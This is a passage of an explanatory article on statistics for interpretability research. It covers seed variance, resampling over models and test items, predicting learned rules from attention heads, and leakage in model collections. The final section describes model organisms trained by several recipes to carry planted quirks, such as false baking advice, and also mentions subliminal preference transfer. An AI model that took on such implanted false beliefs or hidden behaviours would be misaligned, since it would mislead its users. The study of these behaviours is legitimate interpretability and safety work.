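Suppose a researcher trains one autoencoder on each of two retrained networks and finds that 40% of the features match. If only 42% match between two autoencoders trained on the same network, the 40% is not evidence that the networks differ, because the method could hardly have shown closer agreement. For a fair comparison, both figures need the same matching rule, and it has to work across networks, for example by comparing when features are active on the same texts.

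Low noise between reruns makes a cross-model test easier to interpret, but it cannot predict the test's result. A method that always identified the last layer as the important one would be perfectly stable but reveal nothing about any model.

Using the same analysis seed for every model to remove the noise can hide the instability and may even create false agreement. An earlier study matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose point out that all the autoencoders in that study started from the same seed, which may have produced some of the matches. Using different analysis seeds for different models is safer.

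For a numerical score, method noise adds another layer to the variance. Let σ_A² be the variance between repeated analyses of one model. If a researcher runs R independent analyses on each of M models, the variance of the overall average is

σ_M²/M + σ_A²/(MR)

plus the image terms from the worked example. Suppose the between-model standard deviation σ_M is 0.05, as before, and σ_A is 0.10:

| Models | Analyses per model | Total analyses | Standard error of the average |
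|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.051 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.026 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.016 |

For a claim about the training procedure, a hundred analyses of one model are no better than one analysis of each of five models. The spread among the hundred results would give a standard error of 0.01, which is correct for that model but about five times too small for the training procedure.

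As with images, the researcher should average the R results for each model before comparing models. With only one analysis per model, 80% of the variance between the models' scores in this example would be method noise, and the models would seem to differ much more than they do. By repeating the analysis, the researcher can estimate σ_A², then subtract σ_A²/R from the variance of the model averages to estimate σ_M².

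If training a model takes c times as much compute as analysing it once, the most efficient number of analyses per model is R = (σ_A/σ_M) × √c. In the example, if training takes 25 times as much compute as one analysis, this gives ten analyses per model.

Features and circuits are harder to average than numbers, but a researcher can count how often each one appears. The vote over 1,000 subsets in the image study does this for channels. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several autoencoders on one model, removed near-duplicates, and built a new autoencoder from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed the model's activity about as well as an ordinary autoencoder. A researcher can then look for matches between models among only these stable features, as long as the claim is limited to them. If feature X appears in only six of ten analyses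 of a model, the researcher should report that frequency, not just the six successes.

Rerunning the method does not remove errors that all the models share, such as those from an unusual set of prompts or unusual settings. To check the settings, the researcher can repeat the whole cross-model test with other reasonable settings and report both results.

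## Sampling both models and test items in a study of gender bias

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that allows for chance in the choice of both models and test items, and applies it to gender bias in language models. The study measured behaviour, not internal features, but the method works for any score that can be recorded for each model on each test item. The study had 25 models per procedure but only 60 independent test items, and the shortage of items mattered more than the number of models. Most studies instead have few models and plenty of test items.

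### Artifacts and procedures

Thousands of papers have discussed BERT, an older language model from Google, often using the same downloadable weights. Sellam and colleagues distinguish claims about an artifact, such as those weights, from claims about the procedure that produced it. "BERT links nurses with women" could be either kind of claim, but a test of the downloadable weights alone supports only the claim about the artifact.

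To study the procedure, the researchers trained 25 new BERT models, changing only the starting weights and the order of the training text. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's AI chips. They released all 25 models so that others could study the procedure without repeating the training.

Researchers usually adapt a pretrained model like BERT by fine-tuning it, or training it further on examples of one task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, two fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model agreed on 93.6% of ordinary test questions, and fine-tuned copies of different pretrained models agreed on 90.1%. On questions where a common shortcut fails, the figures were 88.3% and 81.9%. Accuracy on those questions varied by nearly 20 percentage points depending on the pretraining seed.

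Sellam and colleagues also asked whether their training procedure beats the original BERT procedure at answering questions about a text, and found that it did, by 1.9 to 2.9 points. But they had only one model from the original procedure, so this is evidence that models trained with their procedure beat that one model on average, not that their procedure beats the original one. They recommend caution whenever the baseline is a single model.

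### One redraw by hand

The researchers call their method the Multi-Bootstrap. In the medical imaging study, the paired bootstrap redrew the test scans but kept the trained systems fixed. The Multi-Bootstrap redraws both. With M models and I test items, the steps are:

1. Draw M models at random from the M available, with replacement.
2. Draw I test items from the I available in the same way.
3. Average each drawn model's scores over the drawn items, then average the results over the drawn models.
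4. Repeat these steps many times, for example 1,000, and record the final average each time.

The standard deviation of the recorded averages estimates the standard error. To compare two procedures, the researcher records the difference between their averages instead. The one-sided p-value is the share of repeats in which this difference has the opposite sign to the one claimed.

Suppose three models each answer four questions, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

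| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Model C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The overall average is 0.50. In one redraw, chance picks models A, A and C, and items 2, 3, 3 and 4. The new grid is:

| | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
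| Model A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

This redraw gives an average of 0.42. Item 3, which every model got wrong, now counts twice for every model and lowers all their averages. If the researcher drew a separate set of items for each model, the effect of hard items like this one would partly average out across models, and the standard error would be too small. Drawing twelve cells at random from the whole grid would be worse, because it would also fail to keep each model's results together.

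The average of this grid has a standard deviation of 0.12 across all possible redraws of the models alone, 0.14 for the items alone, and 0.21 for both together.

### Paired models and repeated fine-tuning

Some experiments change an existing model, for example by training it a little longer on different text. Each changed model then has a natural partner, the model it came from. In this paired design, whenever a redraw picks seed 7, it picks both the original and the changed version of model 7. An unusually biased original will often give a fairly biased changed version, and subtracting one from the other removes the part they share. If the scores of both versions have variance σ² between seeds and correlation r, the variance of the average difference over M pairs is

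2σ²(1 − r)/M

When the researcher trains new models for the second procedure, no such partners exist. The redraw then picks seeds separately for each procedure but uses the same items for both. This unpaired version sets the correlation r to zero, which Sellam and colleagues consider safe because they see little reason for r to be negative.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, measured some of these correlations using the predictions released with the 25 models. When each pretrained model was fine-tuned with two learning rates to judge the sentiment of film reviews, the two accuracies had a correlation of 0.48, so pairing nearly halved the variance of their difference. Between models saved halfway through pretraining and the same models at the end, two of the three correlations were about −0.5, though these come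 from only five pairs each and are compatible with zero. Pairing is still the right analysis when the design produces pairs, but it does not always make the estimate more precise.

Fine-tuning adds more randomness. In the gender study, the researchers trained five small classifiers on top of each of 25 pretrained models, which gave 125 classifiers but still only 25 independent pretraining runs. Each time a redraw selects a pretrained model, it includes all five of its classifiers and uses their average as the model's score. Redrawing the five separately is unnecessary because random variation in classifier training already adds to the spread among the 25 averages.

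Randomness in fine-tuning explains little of the variation in gender bias. The averages for the 25 pretrained models had a standard deviation of 0.11. When the researchers instead averaged random groups of five classifiers, regardless of pretrained model, the standard deviation was only 0.05. Fine-tuning can matter more for accuracy on other tasks. Knopov and Shvai attribute only 38% of the variance between runs to the pretraining seed on two language tasks and 13% on a third, and the rest to fine-tuning.

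### What the theorem assumes

Sellam and colleagues proved that the distribution of errors in the Multi-Bootstrap's redraws approaches that of the real error in the estimate as the numbers of models and items both grow large in a fixed proportion. The proof assumes that the models and items are independent random samples and that the score is an average over items with finite variance. Thousands of items therefore cannot make up for a handful of models, and bootstraps with very few models tend to give intervals that are too narrow.

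The theorem covers averages over items, but the measure of gender bias is a correlation across occupations. The researchers conjecture that their result extends to measures that behave like averages in large samples, such as AUROC. The extension is plausible for a correlation too, but 60 occupations is not a very large sample.

In a finite grid, the method can also be too cautious. The redraw itself was not new in 2021. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) had described the same resampling of rows and columns, and Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, extended the idea to more than two kinds of grouping. They cite a proof by McCullagh that no bootstrap from a very broad class gives an unbiased variance for such a grid. In the notation of the worked example, redrawing both models and items estimates roughly

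σ_M²/M + σ_I²/I + 3σ_MI²/(MI)

Redrawing both models and items counts the interaction term three times, although the true variance contains it only once. The interaction makes the models' averages differ, which adds the term once, and makes the items' averages differ, which adds it again. Combining the two redraws adds it a third time. This is why redrawing both in the three-by-four grid gave a variance of 0.045, more than the 0.035 from adding the separate variances for models and items. If the interaction dominates, the estimate can be up to three times too large. The excess matters less in large grids because the interaction term is divided by both M and I.

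### The effect of gender-swapped text

Each test sentence contains an occupation and a pronoun, as in "The engineer told the client that she would finish the design on Friday." A classifier has to decide whom "she" refers to. For each of 60 occupations, the researchers measured how much the pronoun's gender affected this decision. They calculated the correlation between these 60 values and the gender balance of the occupations in US labour statistics. A correlation near zero means the classifier's gender preferences have little relation to the occupations' gender balance, and a high one means they follow it.

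The 25 models were about equally accurate, with a mean of 62.6% and a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but their bias correlations ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. A follow-up trained 25 classifiers on each of five pretrained models. The average bias correlation was 0.37 for classifiers built on the seed 0 model and 0.57 for those built on the seed 1 model. This difference supports a claim about those two pretrained models (p = 0.009), but the same procedure produced both.

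The researchers then tried to reduce the bias by training the models on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. First they trained each of the 25 models on this text for another 50,000 steps after the original two million. The average correlation fell by 0.162, from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001 with the paired Multi-Bootstrap), and accuracy hardly changed. This is good evidence that the extra training reduces bias in models trained this way generally, not just in these 25. A comparison of two single models could easily have missed or exaggerated the effect, since seeds 0 and 1 differed by 0.20 without any intervention.

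Next, the researchers trained 25 new models on swapped text from the beginning. The average correlation was lower by a further 0.064, from 0.256 to 0.192. These models had no partners among the earlier ones, so the analysis was unpaired. The researchers ran it three times, redrawing different things. The p-values also allow a rough calculation of the standard errors, assuming normally distributed errors:

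| Redrawn | Estimated change | p | Implied standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 | 0.057 |
| Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 | 0.041 |

A researcher who redrew only the seeds would have reported strong evidence that full retraining reduces bias further, but that analysis treats the 60 occupations as the only ones of interest. If full retraining happened to help more with these occupations than it would with others, redrawing seeds could not reveal it. Redrawing only the occupations treats the 50 trained models as the only ones the two procedures could produce. Each analysis leaves out a source of error and so overstates the evidence for a claim about new models and new occupations.

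The p of 0.132 may be somewhat too high because the interaction is counted three times. If the correlation behaves like an average, the correct variance is at least the variance from occupations alone and at most the sum of the two separate variances. The standard error would then be between about 0.041 and 0.050, and p between about 0.06 and 0.10, which would be suggestive but weak evidence for a further reduction.

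### When more test items would help most

Squaring the standard errors gives a variance of about 0.0017 from the occupations and 0.0007 from the seeds. These figures are rough, since p = 0.005 corresponds to only five redraws out of 1,000, but the occupations seem to have contributed more than twice as much variance as the seeds. Although bias varied widely between individual models, averaging over 25 of them removed most of that variation.

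Doubling the number of occupations to 120 would reduce the standard error from about 0.050 to 0.040. Testing unlimited new models on the same 60 occupations would reduce it only to 0.041. Adding occupations would also take far less time, because each needs only 12 test sentences, while each new model needs days of training. Writing more sentences about the same 60 occupations would help less, because it would not reduce the error that comes from differences between occupations.

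The variance from seeds is inversely proportional to the number of models. With about eleven models per procedure, it would equal the variance from occupations, and with five it would be about twice as large. Which sample adds more variance depends on how much the measure varies between models and between occupations, as well as on the number of each, so a researcher cannot tell just by comparing 25 models with 60 occupations.

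How much variance each source contributes also depends on the task. Knopov and Shvai's figures for 25 pretrained models imply that, for a single model's accuracy on film reviews, sampling 872 test items contributes 3.6 times as much variance as retraining. With the same models, on a task with 277 test items and unstable fine-tuning, sampling the items contributes only about a fifth as much variance as retraining.

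This limits the advice about averaging each model's scores and running the test on the averages. Following that advice here would be equivalent to redrawing only the seeds, which gave p = 0.005. That test would be correct for a claim about new models on these 60 occupations, but it doesn't account for the choice of occupations. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* reports that effects in brain imaging also looked much smaller once the analysis accounted for the choice of stimuli, probably because the experiments had many participants but few stimuli.

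Sellam and colleagues were less careful about the test items when they analysed accuracy. They redrew all 720 sentences as if they were independent, although groups of 12 share an occupation. This probably doesn't affect their conclusion, because the change in accuracy was tiny and not significant even in that analysis.

### Later uses and criticisms

Knopov and Shvai tested the method on simulated models that shared one test set. When results varied greatly with the seed, intervals from redrawing only the items contained the true difference between procedures about 53% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Training more models did not help. Redrawing both models and items gave 94% to 95% coverage with five to eight models per procedure, but only 84% with two. When the interaction between models and items was the main source of noise, coverage was 98% to 100%, as expected, because the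 method counts that noise three times.

In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), resampling the models changed a conclusion. The researchers trained models with five seeds on long-term household records and estimated a gain of 0.0037 in one comparison. When they averaged over the seeds and resampled only the households, the 95% interval was 0.0004 to 0.0075. When they also resampled the seeds, it widened to −0.0031 to 0.0128, and they reported no effect. In *Beyond statistical significance*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) similarly conclude that, in tests of language models in many languages, leaving out either source of variation can make the results look much more precise than they are.

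Researchers with very few seeds have tried to protect themselves in other ways. *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* (2026) uses the same redrawn test sentences for all seeds and models, but accepts a claim only if a t interval with 2 degrees of freedom agrees. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors with three training seeds, replaces the double redraw with a sum:

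SE² = V_boot + s²/3

V_boot is the variance from redrawing the people in the test data, and s² is the variance between seeds. This formula is simpler and counts the interaction twice instead of three times. The intervals again use 2 degrees of freedom, which makes them more than twice as wide as normal intervals. That width is reasonable if most of the uncertainty comes from the three seeds, but too cautious if most of it comes from the people.

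*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which examines the internals of language models, also adds a term for seeds to a bootstrap over test items. Some of its training conditions had only one seed, so the researchers estimated their variance from conditions with several. This is better than assuming no variance, but it assumes that results vary equally across seeds in every condition. That assumption can be badly wrong, as in Jordan's results for two sizes of BERT, where one varied ten times as much as the other.

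A researcher can also bootstrap over test items alone and limit the claim to the models already trained. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) states that its intervals account only for the choice of test problems, with the trained models held fixed, and reports the result for each seed separately.

In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) objects to comparing methods by varying only the seed, because training settings matter too, as Boquet and colleagues found for image classifiers. Of 85 language-processing papers that mentioned random seeds, 24 made such comparisons. The objection applies to claims about BERT in general, but not to Sellam and colleagues' claims about one exact procedure. The original BERT weights scored below all 25 new models at answering questions about a text and above all of them at recognising duplicate questions.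 Differences in training settings may be part of the reason.

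## Predicting the behaviour of unseen models from their attention heads

Sellam and colleagues measured how the models from one training procedure behave on average. A researcher may also want to predict what one new model will do by looking inside it. Testing how well this works takes many models, because each model provides only one prediction to check. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to judge strings of brackets. They then used each model's attention heads to try to predict how it would judge strings unlike any in its training data.

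### Two rules that fit the same training data

Each model reads a string of up to 40 brackets and answers true or false. Under the equal-count rule, the answer is true if the string has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nested rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones as the string is read from left to right.

| String | Equal-count rule | Nested rule | Used for |
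|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | true | true | training |
| `())(((` | false | false | training |
| `))((` | true | false | testing only |

Half of the 200,000 training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a model could learn either rule and get every training string right. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of these two kinds. Li and colleagues then tested the models on 1,000 strings like the one in the last row, counting "false" as the correct answer. A model that always follows the nested rule therefore scores 100%, and one that always follows the equal-count rule scores 0%.

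On these unfamiliar strings, 66 models scored exactly 0% and 28 scored at least 90%, but only three scored 100%. Another 18 followed neither rule and answered "true" whenever the string began with an opening bracket, scoring about 55%. That shortcut would get half of the false training strings wrong, so these models must have used it only on the unfamiliar strings. A larger held-out set of familiar strings would not have revealed these differences.

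The models covered 18 combinations of depth (one, two or three layers), heads per layer (two or four) and strength of weight decay (three levels). Weight decay steadily shrinks the weights during training. Depth and weight decay strongly affected which rule a model learned. No one-layer model learned the nested rule, two-layer models tended to learn it, and some three-layer models learned it while others did not.

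With all the settings fixed, changing only the random starting weights or only the random order of the training data could also change accuracy on unfamiliar strings. The difference exceeded 90 percentage points in the most extreme case, and differences of at least 10 points were common. Jordan's finding that seeds hardly affect accuracy on familiar photographs therefore cannot be used to predict how they affect behaviour on unfamiliar data.

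### From attention weights to one label per model

Li and colleagues looked at how each head distributes its attention at the marker that ends the string, where the model gives its answer. They call a position a violation if, by that point, closing brackets outnumber opening ones. A head tracks violations on a string if a single cut-off separates its attention to the violations from its attention to all the other brackets. The violations can be on either side of the cut-off. Two made-up heads show the difference:

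| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `(` | `(` |
| Violation? | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Attention of head A | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Attention of head B | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Head A tracks violations on this string, since any cut-off between 0.08 and 0.40 separates the violation from the other positions. Head B does not, because it gives the violation less attention than position 4 but more than position 5.

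A hierarchical head is one that tracks violations on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both violations and other positions. A model with at least one such head gets the label "nested". The largest models have 12 heads, and up to 500 of the 1,000 familiar test strings can contain violations, so this method can reduce up to 6,000 measurements to one yes or no. A single label per model suits the claim, which is about which rule each model follows. The labelling method ignores the unfamiliar strings, so the behaviour it is supposed to predict plays no part in choosing the head.

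Li and colleagues first applied the rule to the 180 models with two or three layers, counting a model as nested if it scored above 50% on the unfamiliar strings. Of the models with a hierarchical head, 96% were nested (precision), and 68% of the nested models had such a head (recall). The head is therefore a strong sign that a model follows the nested rule, but its absence is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't. This fits the earlier *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), which shows that a transformer can handle nested brackets even if it spreads its attention evenly. Such a model would have no hierarchical head to detect.

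### Tests on held-out models

These figures describe the same models in which Li and colleagues had noticed the heads, so they also compared three predictors on held-out models. The first was the hierarchical-head rule. The second used five general statistics of attention at the end marker, such as the largest weight and the share that goes to the last tenth of the string. It took each statistic's highest, average and lowest values across a model's heads and combined the resulting 15 numbers, without using any information about nesting. The third used only the training settings (depth, number of heads and weight decay).

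The researchers split the 270 models at random into 150 for fitting and 120 for testing, and repeated this 50 times. In a stricter test, they held out all 30 models that shared a depth and a weight decay, and fitted the predictors on the others. The table gives each predictor's AUROC for telling nested models from the rest:

| Predictor | Random split of models | Whole setting held out |
|---|---|---|
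| Hierarchical-head rule | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the random split, a model's settings alone predicted its rule better than its attention did, but attention was the better predictor when a whole setting was held out.

### How a random split of models can flatter a predictor

The random split keeps all of each model's data on the same side, so it avoids the row leakage described at the start. But each combination of settings produced 15 models, and on average about eight of them are in the fitting set. A predictor can learn how models with those settings usually turn out and apply that to the other seven.

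Suppose that 27 of 30 models with one setting learn the nested rule, compared with 3 of 30 with another. A predictor based only on the setting will have an AUROC of 0.90 across all 60 models, but only 0.50 within either setting. Any internal measure that differs between the settings can have an inflated AUROC for the same reason. A statistic that depended only on the number of layers would seem to predict a model's rule well, especially as a third of the 270 models had one layer and never learned the nested rule.

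The random split is the right test if a researcher plans to train more models with the same 18 combinations, and the score of 0.95 is then a good reason to use the settings instead of the attention heads. The score is misleading only as evidence that the heads reveal something the settings do not, or that a predictor will work for models trained in other ways.

The fall from 0.95 to 0.54 is less informative than it looks. All 30 models in a held-out setting have the same depth and weight decay, so the settings-only predictor can tell them apart only by whether they have two or four heads per layer. Li and colleagues found that the number of heads had no significant effect on accuracy on unfamiliar strings. The predictor was therefore almost certain to score close to 0.5, even if it had estimated the share of nested models in the new setting perfectly.

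The head rule fell from 0.85 to 0.73 because the stricter test removes comparisons between models with different settings, which are easier. Two models chosen at random from the 270 share a depth and weight decay only about 11% of the time, so most comparisons in the random split are of this kind. Unfamiliar settings don't explain the fall, because the rule used the same 80% threshold throughout and learned nothing from the fitting models.

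The 0.73 is still the most useful number in the table for an interpretability researcher, because it means that among models trained in nearly the same way, the heads carry information about which rule each one learned. Li and colleagues also made a simpler comparison that supports this, looking separately at each setting in which some multilayer models scored above 50% and others below. In every one, the median score of models without a hierarchical head was no higher than the bottom quartile of those with one.

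It is less clear that understanding the heads improved the predictions, because the 15 general numbers did about as well as the head rule, which was designed around nesting. The head rule's advantages are that it does not have to be fitted on other models and that a person can see why it flagged a particular model. But someone interested only in prediction would have little reason to prefer it.

### How many independent models there were

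The 15 models for each combination came from five sets of starting weights crossed with three data orders. This is the same kind of grid as models and images in the worked example. If σ_W² is the variance due to starting weights, σ_D² the variance due to data order, and σ_WD² the variance due to their particular combination, the average over the 15 models has variance

σ_W²/5 + σ_D²/3 + σ_WD²/15

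The 15 models would count as three independent models if only data order mattered, and as 15 if only the particular combination of starting weights and data order mattered. Li and colleagues found that starting weights and data order had effects of similar size. If the two effects were equal and did not interact, the 15 models would count as about four.

The study also used only three data orders, and models with the same order were trained on the same strings in the same sequence, whatever their settings. Models with the same depth and weight seed probably started from identical weights too, since neither weight decay nor the number of heads changes the number of weights. Models with a held-out setting therefore still share seeds and data orders with the other models. A stricter test would predict the behaviour of models whose settings, starting weights and data order were all new.

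Repeating the random split 50 times does not help with this. Two test sets of 120 models drawn from the same 270 share about 53 on average. The spread across splits measures how much the score depends on how the models are divided, and dividing it by √50 would not give a valid standard error.

The stricter test has even less data. An AUROC can be computed only where some models learned the nested rule and others didn't, which was true of six of the nine combinations of depth and weight decay. These must be the two-layer and three-layer settings, since no one-layer model learned the nested rule. Even if the 30 models in a setting were independent and split equally between nested and other, the AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.11 by chance alone. Averaging over six settings would reduce that to about 0.04, but the shared seeds and data orders could easily double it. The two internal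 measures probably do better than chance, but the difference between 0.73 and 0.75 is too small to distinguish from noise.

### A second task with 79 models

Li and colleagues tried the same approach on 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. In training, moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front always gave the right question. The two rules disagree on a statement such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." The rule based on word order begins the question with "Doesn't", while the rule based on sentence structure begins it with "Does".

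All 79 models learned the training data perfectly. In 59 of them, at least one head in the first three layers gave the main auxiliary more than 0.2 of its attention on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Having such a head predicted structural behaviour on unfamiliar sentences with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85.

These figures imply that about 45 of the 59 models with the head followed the structural rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it. That is a real difference, but labelling every model "structural" would already have a precision of 0.67, because roughly 53 of the 79 models followed that rule. The choice of cut-offs does not seem to explain the result, since models with the head scored higher on average for every attention cut-off from 0.025 to 0.40 and every threshold from 50% to 100% of sentences.

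In five-fold cross-validation, the AUROC was 0.76 for the head and 0.72 for the general attention statistics. All 79 models had the same settings and differed essentially only in seed, so a predictor could not benefit from recognising the settings. The 0.76 should therefore be compared with the 0.73 from the held-out bracket settings, not with the 0.85 from the random split. It is encouraging that the first two are so close. But this tested the general approach, not the original rule, because the new task required defining a different kind of head.

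### Predicting a rule without causing it

To test whether the heads cause the behaviour, Li and colleagues forced all the heads in each bracket model to spread their attention evenly. Models with hierarchical heads that always attend more to violations followed the nested rule less after this change. Models with hierarchical heads that attend to violations only if the string ends in one followed the rule more closely, so these heads had predicted the rule while making the models follow it less. In the question task, disabling the predictive heads changed accuracy by less than one point on average.

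An attention head can indicate that a model has learned a rule even if the model doesn't use the head to apply it, perhaps because the head develops as a side effect of learning the rule. Researchers can't confirm this kind of sign by experimenting on a single model. They have to check whether the head and the rule occur together in other models, so the number of independent models is especially important.

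### Holding out whole architectures

A researcher who wants to use a predictor on a new type of network has to hold out whole types of network for testing, as well as settings. In 2020, a group of computational neuroscientists trained artificial networks with different learning rules (procedures for changing the strength of connections). They then tested whether a classifier could identify the rule from summary statistics like those an experimenter might record in a brain. They held out whole architectures for testing, which was the right precaution because a brain doesn't share an architecture with any of the simulated networks.

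Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, show how much can change at each step away from the fitting models. They trained about 120,000 very small image classifiers, 30,000 on each of four sets of images, and predicted each network's accuracy from simple statistics of its weights. They measured how well a predictor ranked the networks, and their rank correlations can be converted into the share of pairs placed in the right order, ignoring ties. For a predictor fitted to networks trained on grey versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, this gives:

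| Networks being ranked | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Same architecture and images, new settings | 97% |
| Same architecture, other images | 84% to 88% |
| Much larger architectures, colour CIFAR-10 photographs | 64% to 80% |

Guessing would put 50% in the right order, so some of the relation between weights and accuracy carries over to other architectures. The last row slightly exaggerates how much changing the architecture lowers performance, since the predictor for the larger networks could use statistics from only the final layer. Even so, the 97% would have been a poor forecast of how well the method works on a different kind of network.

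### Hidden relatives in public collections

Training hundreds of models is expensive, so many researchers use public collections, often called model zoos. Models in a zoo can be related in ways that their file names don't show.

Unterthiner and colleagues trained each network with a different combination of settings and a single seed, so that near-copies would not land on both sides of a split. They note that an earlier collection had three seeds per combination, and that researchers using it had not kept those three networks on the same side. The quantity being predicted was the gap between a network's accuracy on training and test images. Its variance was about 10⁻⁵ among siblings, the networks that differed only in seed, and 10⁻³ among all networks. A predictor that matched a network to a sibling and copied the sibling's value would have an error variance of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. It would therefore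 account for about 98% of the variance without learning anything about why networks differ. In a random 80:20 split, a test network would have at least one of its two siblings in the fitting set 96% of the time. Unterthiner and colleagues did not rerun the earlier analyses, so they say only that this shortcut may have affected the results.

Using one seed per combination prevents the problem but makes it impossible to measure how much seeds matter. Keeping several seeds and putting all models from the same combination on the same side of the split avoids both difficulties.

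Checkpoints from the same training run are even more similar. *Model Zoos* (Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues, 2022) released 50,360 image classifiers, most of them with 51 checkpoints, one from before training and one after each of 50 passes through the data. If a researcher randomly put 70% of these checkpoints in the fitting set, a test checkpoint from the middle of a run would have a 91% chance of having the checkpoint just before or just after it in that set. *Model Zoos* therefore keeps all checkpoints from a run on the same side of its published split.

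That removes the leak but does not make the checkpoints independent. In one of their collections, 1,000 larger networks differ only in seed, and their final accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Yet simple weight statistics accounted for 97% of the variance in accuracy and more than 99% of the variance in how long a network had been training. The predictor had probably learned mainly to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones. Testing it on finished networks would require using one checkpoint per run.

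A collection like that also cannot support a test on new settings, because its models all share one combination of settings. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026) noted this limit of the existing collection in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* and trained new collections with varied settings.

Shared seeds can leak information even between models with different settings. Schürholt and colleagues built pairs of collections that allow a direct comparison. Both members of a pair use the same combinations of settings, with ten networks for each. In one, every network has its own random seed. In the other, every combination uses seeds 1 to 10, so many networks start from identical weights. The researchers then used a simple linear classifier to predict which of four methods had set a network's starting weights:

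| Information given to the classifier | New seed for every network | Seeds 1 to 10 reused |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 34% to 49% correct | 67% to 98% correct |
| Summary statistics of each layer | 51% to 94% correct | 52% to 93% correct |

The ranges cover eight pairs of collections. With all the weights, the classifier did much better when seeds were reused, even though it was always predicting networks outside the fitting set, apparently because it could detect starting weights shared with networks in that set. It could not do this from summary statistics, and their scores differed by at most about 3 points within each pair.

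The same leak affected predictions of accuracy. For the smallest networks trained on handwritten digits, a linear predictor given all the weights did worse than guessing the average when the seeds were new, but accounted for about two thirds of the variance when they were reused. Reusing seeds is still sensible for comparing two settings, because it removes one source of difference. A researcher who wants to predict networks with new seeds should hold out whole seeds or use a collection that never repeats them.

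The bracket study also reused its seeds across settings. Its predictors used attention summaries rather than raw weights, so they probably could not recognise which seed a model started from, but only a test with new seeds could confirm that.

Van der Wal and colleagues released some extra Pythia models that were supposed to differ from the original only in their starting weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that these models had not used different seeds for their starting weights, so they trained two replacements. The error does not seem to affect Trott's study of previous-token heads, which used models whose seed changed the data order as well.

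Tang and colleagues also found signs that shared starting weights can matter long after training begins. They studied subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preference, such as a liking for bears, by training on number sequences the other generated. Among Pythia models that shared starting weights but not data order, 47% of the trained copies showed a stronger preference than any control, compared with 16% among models that shared data order but not starting weights. The pattern did not hold in a second family of language models, where the figure was 37% for models with the same starting weights but different training text, and 48% for models with the same text but different starting weights.

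A researcher who treats such models as independent may therefore be testing a predictor on models closely related to those used to fit it. If a collection includes the weights saved before the first training step, the researcher can compare them to check whether two models started from different weights.

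## Models trained by different recipes to show the same behaviour

To score an interpretability method, researchers need models in which they already know what the method should find. They therefore train models, called model organisms, to show a known behaviour. A method that finds the behaviour in one model organism may also work on other runs of the same recipe, on models given the same behaviour by another recipe, or on models that picked up an unwanted behaviour during ordinary training. Safety researchers care most about the last group but cannot sample from it, so they make model organisms instead and hope that the results carry over.

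In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller change, from one training recipe to another. They used several recipes to train models to show the same behaviour, made it about equally strong in each model, and checked whether interpretability methods found it equally well.

### The models and their students

The researchers chose three harmless behaviours. The table gives the share of relevant prompts on which OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model, showed each one before and after training:

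| Behaviour | What the model does | Before training | After training, by recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CakeBake | Gives false baking advice, such as an oven temperature of 450°F | 3% | 23% to 31% |
| ItalianFood | Favours Italian dishes when discussing food | 3% | 9% to 15% |
| MilitarySubmarine | Brings up submarines when discussing military topics | 21% | 73% to 81% |

Six of the seven recipes fine-tune a finished model, using three methods in two versions each. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Transcript distillation trains the model to imitate conversations that show the behaviour. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on invented documents that describe the behaviour. One version of each method uses only behaviour-related data, and the other mixes in an equal amount of unrelated data.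 The seventh recipe, integrated DPO, adds the behaviour to the preference data of the model's original training, where it makes up less than 2.5% of the examples. This recipe is probably closest to how a real model would pick up a quirk.

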